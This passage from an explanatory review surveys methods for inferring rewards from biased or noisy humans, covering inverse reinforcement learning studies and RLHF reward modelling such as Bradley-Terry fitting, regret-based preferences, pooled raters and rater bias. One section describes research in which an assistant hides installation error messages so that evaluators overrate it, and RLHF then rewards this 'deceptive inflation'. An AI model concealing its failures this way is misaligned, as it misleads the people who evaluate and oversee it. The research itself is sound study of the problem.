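| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. Much of this gain came from detecting whether the demonstrator was noisy. The rational assumption did better than the Boltzmann one for all six demonstrators without noise, and worse for all six noisy ones. An engineer who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and chose the assumption to match, would have averaged 85.7%. Learning the planner improved on that by 3.8 points with some rewards known and by 0.7 points with none known. The gains were large only for noisy hyperbolic discounters,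 and only when some rewards were known.

Shah and colleagues attribute the modest results to the network, which only approximates planning. Even when the demonstrator was rational and the network had learned to imitate rational people, so that its model was correct, it scored only 87.3%, compared with 98.1% for an exact planner. They conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner.

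Their full results suggest this conclusion is too pessimistic. The exact planner, which assumed a nearly rational person, also did well with biased demonstrators who made no random errors. But it scored only 8.7% with the plain Boltzmann demonstrator and averaged 71.9% over all 12 demonstrators, well below the learned planners. An exact planner with a beta fitted to each demonstrator might have beaten all the learned planners.

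Another test shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Shah and colleagues removed the initial training on a rational person, so the network learned the planner and the rewards together without assuming that the person was nearly rational. The score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version better predicted what people would do after the walls of the grid had moved. For the rational demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version with the initial training. An engineer who chose the version with the better predictions would therefore have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about the reward.

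### Learning one bias at a time

Later researchers have mostly tried to learn less than a whole planner. Several choose the type of bias in advance and estimate its strength from behaviour. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, choosing the type in advance was often sufficient to improve inference.

Banerjee and colleagues apply this approach to attention. In their model, a driver notices only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others did not exist. The probability of noticing a particular set of objects is proportional to

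exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects + attention bias)

Here the value is what the plan would actually earn, including any crash with something the driver missed. The attention bias adds a weight for each object of a given type. Suppose noticing a patch of ice would improve the plan by 3 points, and the driver has a weight of −10 for ice. Noticing the ice lowers the exponent by 8, so the odds of noticing it are about 1 in 3,000. If the ice could send the car into a parked vehicle and noticing it were worth 50 points, the same driver would almost certainly notice it.

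The computer is given the reward and looks for the attention-bias weights that make the driving most probable. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers in a small grid world, with 125 drives each. The computer recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but not the weight for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers tended to notice one whatever their bias, so their driving gave little evidence of that bias. In ten scenes from real traffic, 12 minutes of simulated driving was enough to estimate three other attention biases.

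They also tested whether ordinary reward inference could explain an inattentive driver's behaviour by inferring that the driver liked ice. It could not in one scenario, which they selected to make this point. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the best-fitting model predicted more erratic driving that largely avoided one of them. An engineer can tell from a poor fit like this that the planner is wrong, but only because the model allowed just a few specific rewards. A model with enough freedom in its planner and reward can fit any behaviour.

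*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models forgetful people with a simulated user who must look at an object in one room of a maze and then walk to the matching object elsewhere. At each step, each remembered sighting disappears with a fixed probability, and the user acts sensibly on whatever memories remain. At a forgetting rate of 0.4, a single sighting has only an 8% chance of surviving five steps, so the user stays longer to collect several. At 0.7 the user goes back to check, and at 1 the user guesses.

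The computer keeps a list of possible forgetting rates and simulates what a user with each rate might remember. After every action, it gives more weight to the rates that made that action likely. Rates of 0.4 and 0.6 were hard to tell apart at first, but after 100 steps the average error was below 0.01. An assistant trained to use these estimates learned to remind moderately forgetful users of what they had seen and to tell very forgetful ones where to go. These results are good, but the problem was easy because the computer was given the reward, the maze and how memories decay, and the simulated user matched its model exactly.

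### Limits on how badly people do

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling biases at all. For each demonstrator, an engineer declares a number epsilon, the most that this person's behaviour could fall short of the best. The computer then keeps every reward function r for which

best possible return under r − demonstrator's return under r ≤ epsilon

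With several demonstrators, it keeps only the reward functions that pass this test for all of them, so adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged.

The method depends on the engineer declaring an epsilon at least as large as the person's actual average loss. In the canteen example, the myopic person takes the snack 65% of the time, although the meal is worth 1.07 more to them at the moment of choice, so their average loss is about 0.69. If the engineer declares an epsilon of 0.7, the computer keeps the true value of R, which is 3, but also the false value of 0.5, under which the person would lose only 0.20. It then cannot determine which value is correct. If the engineer declares 0.3, the computer discards the true value and keeps the false one.

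A computer can learn suitable rewards from several demonstrators if they make different mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that this works even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as together they reveal what is wrong with each bad candidate reward. In their main test, a grid contained 20 portals and each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one. The researchers measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, with 0 being a perfect score. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, though that method used a fixed beta of 1.

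They also trained a small language model to score sequences of calls to arithmetic tools, using five simulated demonstrators who each understood one tool. The model scored the correct sequence higher than a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

An indifferent person's reward function, which gives every action the same value, passes every test here, because nobody can fall short of the best if everything is equally good. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues exclude it by choosing the reward that most favours the demonstrators over some policy that the engineer knows to be worse. This is another normative assumption, as is the choice of epsilon. They admit that engineers may not know the right limits, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually.

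### A test with real people

Only one of these recent methods has used human data. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred rewards from 52 people who guided a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. Their model assumes that each person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. For each task, the model has four policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. A separate network learns how much weight to give each policy in each state.

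On new episodes, the model's most likely action matched the participant's 64.7% of the time in the crossing task and 71.8% in the driving task. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight scored 54.9% and 62.9%. Behaviour cloning, which infers no reward, was more accurate than either, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

Predictions of behaviour improved, but it is less clear that the inferred rewards did. They correlated strongly with those from the standard method, at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, which is close to the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. The rewards do look plausible. In the crossing task, they favoured moving forward over standing still in all ten types of situation that the researchers compared, although participants stood still more often in six. We would expect this of people who want to cross but wait for cars. However, agreement with another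 method and with the participants' own actions is not independent evidence that a reward is right.

The study's independent measures were questionnaires, which the researchers compared with foresight rather than reward. People whose foresight varied more reported less anxiety (correlation −0.30, p = 0.03), but the link was no longer significant after adjusting for how well they did the task. More impulsive drivers changed their foresight more when a car was ahead (correlation 0.42 after the same adjustment, p = 0.003). The estimates of that change reproduced poorly between training runs, so this result is tentative too.

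None of the four methods has inferred a reward from real people and confirmed it independently:

| Work | What the computer needs in advance | What it infers | Source of behaviour | Independent check on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | The reward and the types of attention bias | Strength of each bias | Simulated drivers | Infers no reward |
| Zhu and colleagues | The reward and the way memories decay | Rate of forgetting | Simulated users | Infers no reward |
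| Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues | A limit on each person's shortfall | A set of rewards | Simulated demonstrators | Known best behaviour |
| Kim, Jeong and colleagues | The possible planning depths | One reward, and foresight in each state | 52 and 47 real people | None |

### When the computer knows the bias but not the reward

Even a perfect model of a person's bias may leave the reward uncertain. The hyperbolic discounter at the doughnut shop divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + d. Suppose the computer knows this formula and the person's beta, but sees them choose only at the shop door, where the doughnut is immediate and the cafe is two steps away. After many visits, it can work out that the doughnut feels worth 5 more than the meal. At least two reward functions fit:

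| Doughnut | Meal | Doughnut's advantage at the door | Doughnut's advantage six steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 10 − 15 ÷ 3 = 5 | 10 ÷ 7 − 15 ÷ 9 = −0.24 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 − 3 ÷ 3 = 5 | 6 ÷ 7 − 3 ÷ 9 = 0.52 |

With the rewards in the top row, the doughnut is a temptation, and the person would prefer a route that avoids the shop. With those in the bottom row, they just like doughnuts more. An assistant that plans their walk has to distinguish these cases, but the person's choices at the door are the same in both. Exponential discounting does not cause this problem, because it never reverses a preference as the rewards come closer.

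Choices made further from the shop would settle this example, but the person may never face one. In 2025, Skalse and Abate proved that when people do not discount exponentially, their behaviour does not in general reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy for them. Someone also has to decide whether "best" means what the person prefers six steps away or what they prefer at the door, and that cannot be learned from their behaviour either.

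## Comparisons used to train language models

Developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude also infer rewards from people, mainly by asking raters which of two responses to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward function to many such choices and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly on it. When fitting the function, they normally treat raters' errors as random, as in the joystick examples.

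### The Boltzmann model with two options

Let r(a) and r(b) be the rewards of two responses. The Boltzmann model gives the probability that a rater prefers a as

exp(beta × r(a)) ÷ [exp(beta × r(a)) + exp(beta × r(b))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(beta × r(a)) leaves

P(a preferred to b) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−beta × (r(a) − r(b)))]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and is also used to rank sports teams. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give "Boltzmann-rational" as another name for it.

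*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a random utility model in which the independent errors belong to different raters. A given rater's choice is then certain, and the randomness comes from not knowing which rater will answer.

Errors that raters share violate the assumption that errors are independent. If most raters give long answers more credit than they deserve, the fitted reward will include a bonus for length, and hiring more raters of the same kind will not remove it.

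### Fitting a reward model

A ranking of chatbots can give each one its own score, because each takes part in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a public ranking of 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 for each model on average. In training data, by contrast, a response typically appears in only one comparison, and the reward function must also score responses that nobody has compared. Engineers therefore train a neural network, called a reward model, to turn any prompt and response into a score. They adjust it to minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

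−log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

When beta is 1, the gradient from a comparison widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. If the chosen response scores only 0.2 more than the rejected one, P is 55% and the gradient is 0.45. At a difference of 2, P is 88% and the gradient is 0.12. If three in four raters prefer the same response, the opposing gradients cancel when the scores differ by the logarithm of 3, or 1.10. The joystick example gave the same difference when six of eight pushes were to the left.

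Engineers then use the reward model to train the language model. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average. A penalty usually limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

### When a correct ranking is enough

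Sun and colleagues defend Bradley-Terry by arguing that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. If a system picks the best of several finished responses, any increasing transformation of the true reward leads to the same pick. On this view, the exact shape of the raters' noise doesn't matter, and an ordinary classifier that predicts which responses win can replace Bradley-Terry. The argument resembles Skalse and Abate's finding that the Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies if the best action is always the most likely one.

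However, a correct ranking of outcomes is not enough when the outcome of an action depends on chance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some positive amount. A rater who compares outcomes without error will rank winning above the safe result, and the safe result above losing, whatever the size of the prize. But the gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, when it gains 0.5 on average, and not if the prize is 9, when it loses 0.5.

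Raters' noisy comparisons could reveal the size of a reward, as Chan and colleagues showed for Boltzmann choices, but only if the noise has the shape the model assumes. The argument that only the ranking of responses matters was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

The penalty in language-model training also makes the sizes of rewards matter. If its strength is 1 and two responses start out equally likely, a reward difference of 1 gives the better one a 73% probability. Tripling the difference raises that probability to 95%, although the ranking stays the same.

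The defence requires at least that the ranking be right. Errors that consistently favour the wrong response can reverse the ranking, and so can a wrong assumption about what raters are comparing.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

When researchers ask people to compare short segments of behaviour, they usually assume that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people look instead at how far each segment departs from good decisions. They measure this by its regret:

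regret = the sum, over the steps, of [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Here the Q-values are calculated assuming that every later action is optimal, and V(s) is the largest Q-value in state s. If each action has only one possible result in each state, the regret equals the value of the starting state minus both the rewards earned and the value of the final state.

Suppose a van loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination, where the journey ends. In one segment it moves two steps towards the destination, and in another it moves two steps away. Both segments earn −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will be indifferent between them. The first segment has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A Boltzmann model based on regret, with a beta of 1, predicts that people will prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

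Knox and colleagues tested this with real people, recruited online and taught the rewards of a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the reward for each step. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average log loss of 0.57 on test data, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The gap is modest, since these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model also more often inferred a reward that led to nearly optimal driving. Both models always did so with larger training sets, but Knox and colleagues had collected some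 of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without those data.

Summed reward has another weakness. If the van gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, every comparison between segments of equal length would come out the same, but the best plan would be never to arrive. Regret avoids this problem because it depends on what the van should have done.

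Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that most language-model training treats a whole response as a single decision, which largely removes the difference between the two models. The difference should matter more when raters judge part of a longer task, such as a few turns of a conversation.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

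A rater may understand good decisions perfectly and still not know which ones the system made. Language models now search the web and run software, and much of this work happens out of the user's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who applies the Boltzmann formula to what they believe happened:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−beta × (expected return of a, given what the evaluator saw − the same for b))]

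In their main example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so an empty log may mean that it tried nothing or that it failed and hid the failure. Suppose trying nothing is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a concealed failure −6. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure values an empty log at −1.2. At a beta of 1, they prefer the concealed failure to the visible one 98% of the time, while someone who knew the truth would prefer it only 27% of the time. Ordinary RLHF would then reward concealment. The evaluator's belief may be reasonable given what they can see, unlike a mistaken idea of how a joystick works.

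Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the system makes evaluators overestimate it by more than they would overestimate the truly best policy, so it appears to do better. Overjustification is the opposite problem, in which evaluators are too suspicious. Suppose that a quiet, successful installation is worth 6 and that producing a detailed log reduces that value by 1. An evaluator who sees silence and believes there is only a 10% chance of success values it at 0.6, so training favours the installation with a detailed log, which is worth 5. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these two faults.

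Lang and colleagues then gave the computer the evaluator's exact beliefs. In four cases with simulated evaluators, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the remaining case because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the computer can infer only the average value of those two outcomes from the comparisons. Where no such ambiguity exists, Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. They have not tested the method with real evaluators, whose beliefs an engineer would have to estimate.

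### Pooling people with different aims

The fitted reward can also mislead when every rater is well informed and consistent, because raters may want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot that can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and value the information at 10, while the other 80% find it a slight nuisance, worth −1. Its average value is 1.2, so mentioning the grant does more good than harm. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so Bradley-Terry assigns that option a reward 1.39 higher (the natural logarithm of 4).

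If one person with noisy choices picked a response 80% of the time, that rate would indicate how much better the response was. When the data pool many people's choices, an 80% rate indicates how many people prefer the response, but not how strongly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two responses, the fitted rewards follow the order of the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating another response, if the data include every pair equally often. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to B. Removing C would reverse the order of A and B. Raters who understood this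 could also gain by misreporting their preferences.

Pooling does no such harm when the differences between raters are like noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if these differences are independent and have the same distribution for every response, the fitted rewards rank responses in the same order as their average utilities, except under some unusual distributions.

They tested pooling on a public set of human comparisons called HH-RLHF. Some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the reward model did not receive this information. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response, and checked whether each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one:

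| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Pooled data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Pooled data, distribution of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy, a reward model that predicts a probability distribution over scores for each response and ranks the response by a score near the bottom of that distribution. A response that some raters would like and others would consider dangerous therefore ranks low. Without ranking by low scores, the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, so predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The labels came from real people, but Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a chatbot with them.

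Conflicting labels may also push reward models towards irrelevant features. In initial experiments, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on cues such as text format.

### Evidence of biased raters

Recent studies of human annotators suggest that some of their errors are systematic and hard to detect. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Annotators did not detect swapped preferences, and reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change on standard measures.

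*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked suggestions made by an AI system. They made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right value themselves, which suggests that the effort of correcting an error biased them towards accepting it. Comparing two responses is a different task, but requiring a written explanation could have the same effect.

Errors may also vary with a rater's condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit data for changes in a rater's condition during annotation. Such changes could distort many labels in the same direction.

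Biases in trained reward models are less direct evidence about people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and looked for the source in the models' training data. A reward model can learn to favour lists because raters like them or because the good answers raters chose happened to contain them.

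### Setting beta for each response

If some labels are more reliable than others, an engineer could give each its own beta, where Ghosal and colleagues fitted one for each type of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this with a second language model, which judges how likely it is that a rater's chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. If D is that probability, they set

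beta = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−k × (threshold − D))]

In the larger experiment, k was 30 and the threshold was 0.4. Beta then falls from 0.998 at a D of 0.2 to 0.002 at a D of 0.6, so it is close to either 1 or 0 unless D is near the threshold.

The judge assesses the chosen response because people can answer a misleading question correctly. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman and tend to say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, though this is impossible. Lowering beta for every answer to this question would also discount the correct ones, which are especially useful for training.

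Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions. The smaller, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases: anchoring, base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy (as in the Linda problem), the gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size, overconfidence, the regression fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases on 29 biases, after they removed social stereotyping. They turned each question into a pair of answers, one correct and one biased. They used no human raters and simulated the labels, normally with three favouring the biased answer for each one favouring the correct answer.

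They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model with GRPO. On CogBias, the untrained language model answered 42.4% of test questions correctly. After training, the results were as follows:

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers, beta fixed at 1 | Correct answers, beta set for each response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
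| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of beta failed just as badly, as the loss formula implies. When three labels in four favour the biased answer, the best fit gives that answer the higher reward at any positive beta, and changing beta only rescales the difference. With separate betas, the correct answer gets the higher reward if its label's beta is more than three times that of the biased labels. The judge can thus overturn a biased majority, but if every label for a question were biased, no positive beta could make those labels favour the correct answer.

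On BRU, the method raised accuracy from about 10% with a fixed beta to 49.2%. This was 8.3 points higher than the untrained model, but the test had only 21 questions and the difference was not significant. In an ablation on the same set, using only the response's bias score gave 54.6%, while using only the scenario's gave 9.4%, no better than a fixed beta. This supports judging the response.

The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 CogBias biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, training with separate betas improved results by more than 80 points over a fixed beta. For the four biases where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used some correct answers to set up the method. They chose k and the threshold by accuracy on validation data, and for CogBias they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find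 and reverse judgements that tended to be backwards.

These results show that a good judge can make up for bad labels when training a reward model. The labels' own contribution is less clear, because Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with training directly on the judge's verdicts. Every question also had a known correct answer, whereas a rater who prefers a warmer or shorter response may not be making a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and argue that their method applies only to errors that psychologists have documented well.

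### Changing the people instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the formula alone and try to make people's answers fit it. They taught people the rewards of the delivery game and then tried to steer them towards judging segments by either summed reward or regret. One group saw the relevant number beside each segment, which would be impossible in practice because it requires the true reward. Others learned to calculate it, or simply answered a different question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table compares each group's answers with those of a control group:

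| Intervention | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching the calculation | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it, then switching to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

These are results from real people, which Horter and colleagues lack, but the groups were small. The statistical tests compared individual answers, and each person gave up to 50, so the p-values overstate the evidence if one person's answers resemble each other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The answers from that control group already matched regret more closely than the trained group's answers matched summed reward, which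 supports the earlier finding by Knox and colleagues.

Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes significantly shifted answers towards regret instead.

Getting people to answer as the model predicts usually improved the inferred reward, but teaching them to add up rewards made it worse in the original game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being hard to identify from sums, so closer agreement with a model helps only if the answers it predicts contain the necessary information. Their interventions also rely on people knowing what they want and merely expressing it in the wrong form. Teaching raters to calculate regret would not reveal an error message the assistant had hidden, or settle a disagreement between raters with different aims.
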